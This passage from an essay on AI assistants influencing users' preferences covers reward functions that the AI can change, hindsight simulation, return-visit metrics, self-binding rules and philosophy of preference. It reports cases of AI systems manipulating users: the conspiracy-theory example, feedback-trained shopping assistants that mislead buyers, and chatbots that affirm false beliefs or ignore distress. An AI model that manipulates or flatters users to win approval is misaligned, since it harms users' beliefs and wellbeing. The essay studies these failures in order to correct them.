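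Conversations with the warm versions improved people's mood slightly more at the time, but after a month these people were no better off emotionally or socially. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. However, the personal group was no worse off than people who had a single conversation, while the political group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations may have taken time from something more useful. They are cautious about the comparison with single conversations because they did not randomly assign people to the one-month and single-conversation studies.

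Other trials from 2025 show little sign of lasting benefit. In one by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their wellbeing didn't improve. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may also have led to heavier use.

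These findings don't show regret, because Kirk and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they minded becoming attached to a chatbot, and some may have been glad of it. But the trial did find that a month with a warm chatbot increased people's wish for AI companionship, after adjusting for what they had wanted beforehand. A single warm conversation had no detectable effect a month later. If companies ask users what kind of assistant they want after a month with a warm chatbot, the answers will partly reflect the assistant they have been using.

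### An assistant that changes how people judge it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what this does to training. Standard methods assume that a person's reward function, the value she puts on each action, stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on her state of mind, θ, which the assistant can alter. If the person judges each action *a* in whatever state of mind she is in at the time, the total over *H* steps is

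$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$$

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and gives −100 to being shown one. But seeing one turns him into a believer, and a believer gives +100 to each. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to him in either state, and that the system has five chances to act. The value of showing him a conspiracy theory every time then depends on which Bob does the judging:

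| Who judges | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 4 × 100 | +300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 5 × 100 | +500 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 5 × −100 | −500 |

Doing nothing scores 0 in every case, so a system that optimizes for Bob's approval at each moment will convert him if it has at least three chances to act. With only two, the initial −100 and the later +100 cancel out. A system that optimizes only for his final verdict has an even stronger incentive to convert him, because his first objection no longer counts.

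Carroll and colleagues think that recommendation systems trained on clicks resemble the first row. They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback to the second row, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. The users who adopted false beliefs from Claude and continued to approve of it are in much the same position as Bob at the end. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the system tries different answers and keeps those that score well.

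Letting the original Bob decide can trap people in their old preferences, even though it looks safer. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to convert him back if he lost interest. Shortening the system's planning horizon protects Bob here but makes other problems worse. A system that looks only one step ahead has an incentive to show people clickbait, because it doesn't account for their later disappointment.

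Another rule that Carroll and colleagues propose would let the system act only if every version of Bob would be at least as well off as if it had done nothing. This protects every version of him, but in his case it allows only inaction. They compared eight such rules and found that each either risked influence people wouldn't want or was too cautious to be of much use.

The totals don't distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Suppose the assistant instead gives Nora budgeting lessons. She dreads the first one and gives it −100, but it makes her enjoy budgets, and she gives each later lesson +100. The arithmetic is the same as Bob's, yet most people would be glad the assistant persisted with Nora and appalled that it persisted with Bob. The cases differ in whether the new beliefs are true, whether the person agreed to the influence, and whether they could have stopped,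 none of which the totals measure.

### A change of mind or just noise

Bob's change of mind is complete and visible. In practice, people also give different answers to the same question because they are tired or undecided. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. Their main analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including six that came up twice in every session.

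When asked the same question repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question, and they were least consistent on the questions they found hardest. Inconsistency also made people harder to predict. In one test, models trained on individual people's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent.

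Repeating a question both within and between sessions can help separate noise from changes of mind. Suppose someone with stable views picks patient A 90% of the time. Any two of her answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), whether she gives them ten minutes or ten days apart. If she has changed her mind between sessions, her answers will mostly agree within each session and differ across them. Keswani and colleagues found some drift. When they fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions, the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the relationship was weak.

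Drift can also have more than one cause. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the study went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later choices, or they may have got bored, in which case their earlier choices are the better guide. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

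An engineer studying Nora would have the same difficulty. If Nora picked the flattering answer 70 times in 100 in March and 85 times in 100 in May, the increase would probably not be due to chance. But she might have come to like praise more, or her drafts might have improved enough to deserve it.

### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that assistants will inevitably affect what people want, and proposes limits on how they do it. Reflective endorsement, the test of whether people support the course of events by their preferences at the end, is one of five conditions. By itself it would approve of what happened to Bob, since he ends up delighted. The other four are that a system should:

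- avoid setting a person's immediate wants against her goals and values;
- change her preferences only so much, and only so fast;
- not make her factual beliefs less accurate;
- keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

The condition on factual beliefs would rule out Bob's conversion but allow Nora's budgeting lessons. It would also cover the Claude users who adopted conspiracy theories, whose approval would have counted as satisfaction in any survey. But the condition works only if something other than the assistant's judgment checks the facts, because an assistant that tells a user her theory is "CONFIRMED" can't be relied on to notice the error.

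The limit on how far preferences may change has a formula. Let Δ(*t*) be the difference at time *t* between what a person wants and what she would have wanted under some baseline, such as a less influential assistant. The system must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every } t$$

Suppose Nora would keep picking flattering answers 70 times in 100 with a plain assistant, but with her actual assistant she picks them 75 times in the first month, 80 in the second and 85 in the third. The differences of 5, 10 and 15 add up to 30. If *B* were 20, the assistant would exceed the limit in the third month. The paper doesn't specify a value for *B* and leaves open how to measure preferences.

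The choice of baseline matters just as much. For teaching, the paper suggests comparing an assistant with a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about. Nobody can observe what Nora would have wanted with a different assistant, but a company could estimate this for groups of users by randomly assigning them different versions, as Kirk and colleagues did. They found a 5.8-point increase in the wish for AI companionship compared with a cold chatbot. The result might have been quite different if the baseline had been a good friend.

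## Methods for learning preferences that users endorse

To learn what a user would endorse, developers can ask for her judgment later, watch whether she comes back, question her more carefully, or let her set rules in advance. Each method corrects for only some of the reasons immediate feedback misleads. A user may want something she wishes she didn't want, give too much weight to the present, lack information, or describe what she wants in terms that don't match how she judges actual answers.

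### Showing raters the consequences

If a shopping assistant tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, she will probably rate the advice highly whether or not it is true. Training on her rating teaches the assistant to make such claims. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome before they give feedback.

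The method relies on a distinction between two estimates of the same quantity, the total value *U* of what happens to the customer after the conversation:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The conversation ends at step *k*, and the user then acts for *N* steps. The value to her of taking action *a* in situation *s* is *r*, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The foresight value is the *U* she expects given her beliefs after the conversation. The hindsight value is the expected *U* calculated with a world model, a program that predicts what will happen.

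Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to a customer and an unsuitable one −1. The assistant has made her 95% sure that the set is suitable, so its foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The world model's estimate is 30%, so the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A more convincing sales pitch would raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value, provided the world model's estimate doesn't depend on the pitch. The world model may be wrong, but an assistant rewarded on the hindsight value gains nothing by exaggerating.

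Training works like this:

1. A simulated customer talks to the assistants of two shops. Each shop offers the same three products, and only the assistants can see their features.
2. In each shop, she buys one product or leaves without buying.
3. The world model reveals the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature she needed.
4. A simulated rater who has seen the conversations and outcomes picks the better service.
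5. The developers train the assistant on these choices, as they would on ordinary ratings.

The version with immediate feedback skips step 3. Llama 3.1 70B served as the customer, the rater and the world model, and the assistants were much smaller Llama models.

The researchers scored a customer 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if her product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, a customer who paid 400 when the cheapest suitable product cost 300 scored 0.75.

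Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while this true utility fell. These were the final results for one of the assistants, Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

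An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something unsuitable, though they were very happy with the service. The last row supports the idea that a world model can help even if it isn't very accurate.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another assistant, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each participant learned which feature to look for, asked one version about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether their product was suitable. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return what they had bought.

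| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the more honest assistant.

Real people took part only in the testing. To check the simulated people, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The simulated rater agreed with the majority every time, and the simulated customers' actions matched people's 95% of the time. These results are reassuring for shopping, where product features such as 8K resolution are matters of fact, but they are little evidence that a model could predict how Nora will feel in six months about a quarrel with a trustee.

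Hindsight simulation mainly repairs missing information. The customer wants the same feature at a low price throughout, and only her knowledge changes. The method could also correct for impatience if the simulation ran long enough to include the later costs and benefits. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after *N* steps changes the estimated difference in value between two assistants by at most

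$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the error could be as large as 1.1 after 20 steps but only about 0.05 after 50. A shopper finds out almost immediately whether she has the right television, but the benefits of learning to write a budget are spread over years.

The simulated outcome can also leave out something the customer needed to know. In one example, she wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 both had them, but the assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and she bought it. Her score was 770/950, or 0.81. She had no reason to complain, because the simulation revealed only the features of the one she had bought.

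Hindsight doesn't help at all if the user still approves of a mistake after seeing its results, as most of the Claude users who adopted conspiracy theories did. It also doesn't settle conflicts between desires. If a simulation showed Nora that the funder had rejected her draft, she would probably mark down an answer that had missed the draft's faults, but she might still enjoy compliments as much as before.

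### Waiting for real consequences

Simulations are convenient because real consequences are slow to arrive and hard to connect to a particular answer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tried to make that connection with BITE, a browser extension that prompts users for a rating after a conversation and then checks for a related email. It prompts them for a second rating if more than half of all the distinct words in the email and the conversation appear in both.

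Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in eight. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

This is a small pilot. Only one of the five qualities, trust, showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23% of the time. An email can also arrive too early to help. In the researchers' example, the second question comes when a traveller receives her booking confirmation, before she has seen the hotel.

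BITE collects ratings but doesn't train a model on them. Two papers from August 2026 argue that developers should take that step. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call on companies to offer at least one optional mode optimized for long-term wellbeing, with training that rewards delayed outcomes such as less regret and steady progress toward a goal. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes turning measurements of people over time, including signs that they are losing skills, into rewards or constraints. Both are proposals, so the shopping experiments remain better evidence of what such training can do.

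Anderson and colleagues identify the main difficulty as credit assignment, which means working out which answers deserve credit for a result that comes much later. Suppose Nora gets 300 answers over six months and then one decision from the funder. If she wins the grant, the bad answers share the credit with the good ones, and the result also depends on who else applied.

Outcomes may be more useful for comparing whole versions of an assistant. If a better version raised applicants' success rate from 30% to 35%, a company would need about 1,400 applicants with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A service with millions of users could run that test, but it wouldn't show which of Nora's 300 answers had helped.

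Another option is to train on early signs of a later result. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, does this in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). Its system gives an item credit for what the user does later in the same session, with less credit for actions further away. It also penalizes behaviour that predicts poor long-term results, such as opening an image for less than a second. This gives the company plenty of feedback quickly. But the long-term result is largely whether people keep using Pinterest, and they may or may not be glad that they did.

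### Learning from return visits

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for inferring how useful a platform's content is from when people return. Returning seems more deliberate than continuing to scroll. The method builds on the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an impulsive system 1 can keep people on a platform longer than their deliberate system 2 would choose.

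Agarwal and colleagues assume that every session makes another visit more likely for a while, in two ways. Moreish content creates a strong pull that fades quickly, and useful content creates a pull that lasts. The rate of visits at time *t* is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left( \alpha_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')} \right)$$

μ is the person's basic rate of visits, and the sum covers all past sessions, at times *t′*. For each session, α₁ and α₂ are the average numbers of extra visits it directly triggers through impulse and through usefulness, and both depend on what the person saw. β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which these two effects decay. β₁ is larger, so the impulse effect fades faster.

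The paper's simulations usually set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1. Measuring time in days, here is what two invented sessions would do:

| Session | α₁ | α₂ | Extra visits in the first 6 hours | Extra visits after the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly moreish | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Mostly useful | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Each session triggers half an extra visit in total, so simply counting return visits wouldn't distinguish the sessions, but the timing of those visits does. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data and sufficiently varied content, only one set of values fits a person's visits. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the result depends on the assumption that the lasting pull is the useful one.

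In simulations, recommendations based on estimated usefulness gave users the highest possible utility. Recommendations based on engagement gave them about half as much once moreishness and usefulness conflicted even slightly. But the researchers generated the data from their own model, and some of the tests used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. They suggest pooling data from similar people. The proof also assumes that what a person sees doesn't depend on when they visited before, which is unrealistic for a personalized feed or an assistant with memory.

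A return visit is good evidence of benefit when the user has a new task, could easily go elsewhere, and has had time to see how the last answer turned out. For example, Nora might come back in the autumn because her spring application succeeded. A return visit is poor evidence when she comes back within minutes for more reassurance about the same paragraph, enjoys each visit less than the last, or has been trying to stop.

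Some habits also last, and the model explicitly leaves out long-term addiction. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, while their sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7. The trial scheduled their visits, so it didn't measure voluntary returns. But if people kept returning out of such attachment, the model would count that attachment as usefulness.

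Companies already use return visits to choose what to recommend. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio recommender that predicts how many days out of the next 60 a listener will return to a podcast, album or playlist. In repeated A/B tests, it increased engagement with the app. Its designers say they are building "listening habits". Many listeners may be happy to have these habits, but counting return days can't identify which listeners are.

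According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, daily and weekly return rates became the main measures of success for ChatGPT. OpenAI has acknowledged that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. If Nora learns to write budgets and stops asking about them, a system that rewards return visits will count her progress as a failure.

So return visits can help with impatience and unwanted desires that fade quickly, but not with a missing fact the user never discovers, or with the gap between what she means by "concise" and what the engineer counts.

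### Asking better questions

Nora could explain what she means by "concise" if asked in the right way. General questions don't seem to work well, since the priorities that PRISM participants stated hardly helped to predict their ratings. It would be better to show her two actual replies about the funder's overhead cap, one with only "£7,059" and one with the same figure and two lines of working, and ask which kind she wants next time. She could also be told that the short reply doesn't show which reading of the rule the assistant used.

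When a user's desires conflict, the assistant could ask her which one to follow, for example, "When you're judging a final draft, should I leave out praise even if you would enjoy it?" The best time to ask is before she has a draft to show, so that she isn't already hoping for a compliment.

Nora's answers could become a short set of written principles: brief emails, full calculations for budgets, and praise only with a reason. Companies already do something similar for all users. In their study of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues mention that developers often train models partly on synthetic data based on a written specification or constitution. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) lets users control recommender systems in ordinary language. Before adopting Nora's principles, an assistant could show her a few of its old answers rewritten to follow them, so she could correct any that went too far.

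Anderson and colleagues also propose that users choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what it is told, a collaborator thinks the problem through with the user, and a coach challenges them. Nora might want a concierge for thank-you emails and a coach for grant applications. But the right role can change during a conversation, and the paper describes reports of chatbots that stayed enthusiastic after users mentioned distress or lack of sleep.

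### Weighing statements against behaviour

An assistant that has both Nora's principles and a record of what she does still has to combine them. Suppose she says she wants emails of about 100 words, but the drafts she accepts average 180. A standard way to combine two uncertain measurements is to weight each by one divided by the square of its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 40 words for her statement and 80 for an email, one 180-word email gets a fifth of the weight and the estimate is 116 words.

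After 100 emails, the standard deviation of their average has fallen to 8 words. The emails now get 96% of the weight, and the estimate is 177 words. Her instruction has almost no effect because she gave it once and accepts drafts every day.

This calculation assumes that the errors in her behaviour are independent and cancel out. But she may accept long drafts every time because she can't be bothered to cut them. If the engineer allows for a shared error with a standard deviation of 60 words, the 100 emails get only 30% of the weight and the estimate is 124 words. More emails would hardly change that. The engineer has to choose the 60, though, and can't check it from her emails alone.

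A different approach uses people's statements to interpret their behaviour. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) describes an earlier method that uses engagement only insofar as it predicts what people say they value. If Nora tends to ask follow-up questions about answers she later calls useful, the system can learn from those questions even when she doesn't say whether an answer was useful. It can ignore her thumbs-up for compliments if she doesn't tend to call those answers useful later.

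### Lessons from social media feeds

The same paper reports an experiment on the effects of ranking a social media feed by people's stated preferences instead of their engagement. A feed chooses among posts instead of writing answers, but social media companies have ranked feeds by engagement for much longer than anyone has trained chatbots on engagement.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The table gives the effect of engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations:

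| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But participants valued the tweets it selected only slightly more overall, and valued the political ones less, so time spent was a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

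The researchers then re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by those answers and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

Asking people what they want can therefore remove content they dislike but leave content they might disown on reflection. Participants also answered straight after reading each tweet. Some might stand by a wish to see their opponents attacked and others might be embarrassed by it, but the survey didn't measure this. The researchers added a value of their own by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets. This helped to reduce hostility toward the other side sharply, without increasing readers' exposure to their own side.

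Nobody used the re-ranked feed, so its long-term effects are unknown. The pool of tweets was also small, and about half of it had come from engagement ranking. With a larger pool, people might have picked civil tweets from the other side.

### Rules that users set for themselves

A user who can predict what will tempt her may not need the assistant to infer anything. She can set a rule in advance and ask the assistant to follow it even if she later asks it not to. This is called self-binding. The classic example is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens.

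Suppose Nora types this into her settings on Sunday: "Until 30 June, coach me through grant budgets instead of writing them for me, even if I insist." As in the earlier budget example, learning takes 4 units of effort on the day and brings 6 units of benefit later, and she gives half weight to anything in the future. Learning is therefore worth +1 to her on Sunday but −1 on Thursday, when she has a budget to write. On Thursday she asks for the finished budget instead, because that is worth 0.

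The user would cancel the rule if she only had to ask, but a rule she could never cancel would be dangerous. The assistant therefore reminds her of what she wrote, suggests starting with staff costs, and offers two ways to get out of the rule.

The first is an exception for this budget, which takes effect at once but requires some effort, such as writing a few sentences about why this case is different. If that takes 1.5 units of effort, the exception is worth −1.5, which is worse than the −1 for learning, so she carries on learning. If the deadline is tonight and learning would take 10 units of effort, learning is worth −10 + 3 = −7, so she takes the exception.

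The second is to cancel the rule altogether, which takes effect after one day. Cancelling won't help her with Thursday's budget, so she has to think about later ones. For those, the effort and benefit of learning are both in the future, so learning is worth +1 again and she keeps the rule. But if the museum has hired an accountant and learning would now bring her only 2 units of benefit, it is worth −2 + 1 = −1 even in advance. In that case she cancels, and the rule ends on Friday.

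In this example, temptation and a real change of circumstances lead to different choices, so the assistant doesn't have to judge which one it is facing. This works only if claiming an exception takes between 1 and 7 units of effort. Below 1, she would claim an exception every time, and above 7, she would be stuck on the night of the deadline. The rule would also achieve nothing if opening another company's assistant took her less than 1 unit of effort.

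The software would have to help enforce the rule, since models tend to drift from a user's long-term goal toward her immediate request when she keeps pushing. It could store the rule outside the conversation, repeat it to the model before each reply, and provide a button for cancelling it. The memory feature would also have to avoid recording Thursday's "just write it" as a new preference.

Anderson and colleagues propose a coach that comes close to this idea. It may disagree with the user as long as it gives reasons. But they want her to be able to overrule it, and they warn that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist and stop using an assistant. If she can overrule the coach instantly and without effort, it can remind her but not bind her. A further question is whether Nora's wishes on Sunday should have any authority over her wishes on Thursday.

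Self-binding targets impatience and unwanted desires. Nora could just as easily use it to ban praise while she judges a final draft. Self-binding supplies no new information, and it can make a mistaken rule harder to escape. For example, a binding rule that every answer must be short could suppress the warning about bleach, so safety warnings should be exempt.

An expiry date also limits the damage. On 30 June, the assistant could show Nora how many budgets she had written herself, how often she had claimed an exception and what reasons she had given, then ask whether she wanted to renew the rule. Her answer would be much closer to an endorsed preference than the instruction she typed on Sunday, because she would have lived with the rule.

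## Who decides which of a user's preferences count

A binding rule lets Nora's wishes on Sunday overrule her wishes on Thursday. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether her Sunday wishes should take priority, and better data about Nora wouldn't settle the question.

Nora has added another standing instruction, "always challenge me". In March the funder rejects her application. She tells the assistant that she has lost six months of work and would like some comfort.

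Leah, a hypothetical first-year statistics student, gives an AI assistant a problem set due at midnight and writes, "I really do want to learn this, but please just give me the finished answers."

An assistant could follow what each woman chooses now, or what she would endorse on reflection. It could instead do what a good assistant would do, regardless of what she prefers, or apply its developer's written rules.

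### Following the present choice

The economist Robert Sugden defends present choice in "The Opportunity Criterion" (2004) and *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He argues that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they might want, even if their wants are unstable or inconsistent. On this view, if Nora wants challenge in February and comfort in March, an assistant that will supply either serves her better than one that will supply only challenge, and nobody has to decide which request reflects her real preferences.

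Sugden addresses his recommendations to the people concerned, not to a planner who looks after them. An engineer who takes this approach asks what arrangement Nora would agree to, instead of what would be best for her. Sugden also holds that a responsible person treats her past, present and future choices as her own, including those she wouldn't make today. On this view, Nora's request for comfort is as much hers as the instruction it contradicts.

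With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, Sugden also criticised the main alternative in economics in "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016). The paper is about behavioural economists who take people's actual choices, remove the effects of supposed errors, and treat what remains as the true preferences, a method it calls preference purification. It argues that the method represents each person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, although psychology provides evidence only of the shell.

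The paper's argument uses the example of a cafeteria where customers take more cake when it is at the front of the display. A customer who never reasons badly but has ordinary human feelings may still find the cake more tempting there. He has made no mistake that an economist could correct, so correcting mistakes can't establish whether he "truly" prefers cake or fruit.

The temptation account of Nora's ratings is a purification of this kind, since it divides her lean towards praise into a true value and an impulse. Her behaviour can't determine the right division, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Infante and colleagues go further and question whether there is a right division at all.

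The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in "On the Econ Within" (2016) that correcting people's mistakes doesn't require belief in an inner rational agent. That seems right for mistakes of fact. If a customer buys a television because she wrongly believes it has 8K resolution, we don't need a theory of her inner self to see that she made an error by her own standards. John Stuart Mill similarly argued in *On Liberty* that someone may hold back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But neither Nora nor Leah seems to have a fact wrong.

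On Sugden's view, Nora gets comfort straight away, and her instruction stays in her settings until she removes it. Leah gets her answers. The assistant can also offer to explain them, because that adds to her options, but it shouldn't give her explanations in place of the answers.

Sugden's criterion fits a market, where people choose from many offers, but an assistant usually writes a single answer and has to pick some level of warmth and detail for people who have expressed no preference. Leah also expressed two wishes in one message, so "do what she wants now" doesn't fully determine how the assistant should answer her.

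Sugden doubted that people generally want help resisting their impulses. In "Do People Really Want to Be Nudged towards Healthy Lifestyles?" (2017), he questioned whether people who break their resolutions see this as an error for others to prevent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied in 2018 that people differ. Some have clear preferences in advance and need only a little help to act on them. Others know they have a self-control problem. A third group would be content afterwards with any of several outcomes, so asking whether they are better off "as judged by themselves" gives no single answer. Leah may well be in the second group, since she said unprompted that she wanted to learn. Nora could be in the third, equally glad the next day of a kind conversation or a bracing one.

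### Following the reflective self

Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires suggests instead that the assistant should give most weight to the desires a person wants to be moved by. Ideal-adviser theories go further. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie who is ill from dehydration but doesn't know the cause, and who craves milk. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything relevant about his body and circumstances, and reasoned without error, would want him to drink clear fluids. According to Railton, what is good for Lonnie is what this better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want.

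The assistant should ask what a fully informed Leah would want for the Leah who is stuck on question four, not what she would want for herself, because a fully informed Leah already understands statistics and needs no practice. If the stuck Leah has a closed-book exam in May, the informed Leah would probably want her to get hints. If she has been up for two nights with a sick child, the informed Leah might want her to hand in the finished answers and sleep.

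This approach doesn't automatically favour the standing instruction over the later request either. Nora may have had her drafts in mind when she typed the stated preference "Always challenge me", and she would probably not endorse applying it on the evening of a rejection.

Gary Watson raised the best-known objection to Frankfurt in "Free Agency" (1975), which is that a desire about another desire is still just a desire. If Nora wants praise and also wants not to be moved by it, why should the second desire count as more truly hers? It might be a passing mood, or matter less to her than the pleasure of being praised. Appealing to her endorsement of it leads to a regress, because that endorsement would be a third-order desire needing a fourth, and so on.

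Frankfurt offered several replies. In the original paper he said that a person can commit herself so decisively that questions about higher orders no longer arise. Watson thought this arbitrary, since it doesn't explain why stopping there is justified. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt compared the decision to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column twice could keep checking forever, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. Later he proposed that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning she has no inclination to change her situation. Michael Bratman objected that people also stop questioning their desires because they are depressed or exhausted.

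Watson's own solution was to distinguish what people want from what they value, and to give authority to their judgments about what is worth having. Bratman gave that authority to long-term policies, because they keep a person's life coherent over time. His proposal suits assistants fairly well. An assistant has more reason to treat a rule as Nora's own if she has followed it for six months and planned her work around it than if she typed it on an irritable afternoon, even if the wording is the same.

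But some ideals come from other people or harm those who hold them. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that people may adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. Nora may have learned from a harsh manager to see wanting comfort as weak. Leah may be saying she wants to learn because students are expected to say that.

In "On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment" (2000), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who believes that she ought to finish a doctorate in chemistry but is restless and unhappy, and eventually quits. Emily thinks quitting was weak, but the programme is wrong for her, and her feelings responded to good reasons that her considered judgment missed. An assistant that took her reflective view as final would have helped to keep her in the programme.

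Defenders can reply that a preference should count only if the person would still accept it after learning how she came to have it, a test similar to one John Christman has proposed. If Nora traced her rule to the manager and felt that it wasn't really hers, the rule would no longer count. Railton's adviser would know about the manager too. But both repairs make the standard depend less on what Nora has said or done. Connie Rosati has questioned whether the advice of a person transformed by so much information would still have authority over the original person.

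Nobody can consult the ideal adviser, so in practice someone else has to guess what she would recommend, which is dangerous. Isaiah Berlin warned in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) that rulers who claim to know people's "real" selves can ignore what those people say and coerce them in the name of those selves. An assistant that declines to write out a problem set isn't coercing Leah, who can use a different assistant, but the reasoning has the same form. The theory works much better as a set of questions for Leah to ask herself than as a reason to let someone else answer them for her.

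### Following the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) rejects an assumption both approaches share, that the assistant's job is to satisfy the right set of the user's preferences. This view, which the paper calls preferentism, requires preferences to be fairly stable, complete and independent of context. The paper argues that people's preferences are none of these, and that people construct them from reasons and values when they have to choose. If a person's preferences change or conflict between contexts, it is unclear what being aligned with them means.

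Nora's preferences may be incomplete. Suppose she can't rank an hour of comfort against an hour of tough questions, because one offers relief and the other insight. She would prefer a slightly better-written version of the comfort to the original, but may still be unable to rank it against the questions. No single score can represent these preferences. If comfort and questions both scored 5, the improved comfort would score a little more than 5, which would mean she preferred it to the questions. A reward model gives every answer a single score, so it has to rank answers that Nora doesn't.

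Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles. A narrow tool would follow the standards of its task, and a general assistant would follow those of "the normative ideal of a good assistant". Preferences would get their weight from the role, and they would still matter because a good assistant does most of what people ask.

This handles Nora's case easily. A good colleague who had been told "always challenge me" would understand that the request applied to her work. He would be kind that evening, and a few days later he might ask whether she wanted to go through the funder's comments.

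Leah's case depends on the assistant's role. A tutor would give her hints, while a secretary would type up the answers. In an example from the first Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, a developer makes the model a maths tutor and tells it to lead a student towards the solution one step at a time (*Introducing the Model Spec*). In an app like that, Leah wouldn't get finished answers however she asked. A general-purpose assistant has no such instruction, and people disagree about what its job is.

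A user's role also involves other people's interests. Leah's lecturer needs to know what the students understand, and classmates who did the work have an interest in fair marks. Relying on Leah's present or reflective choices protects these interests only as far as she cares about them.

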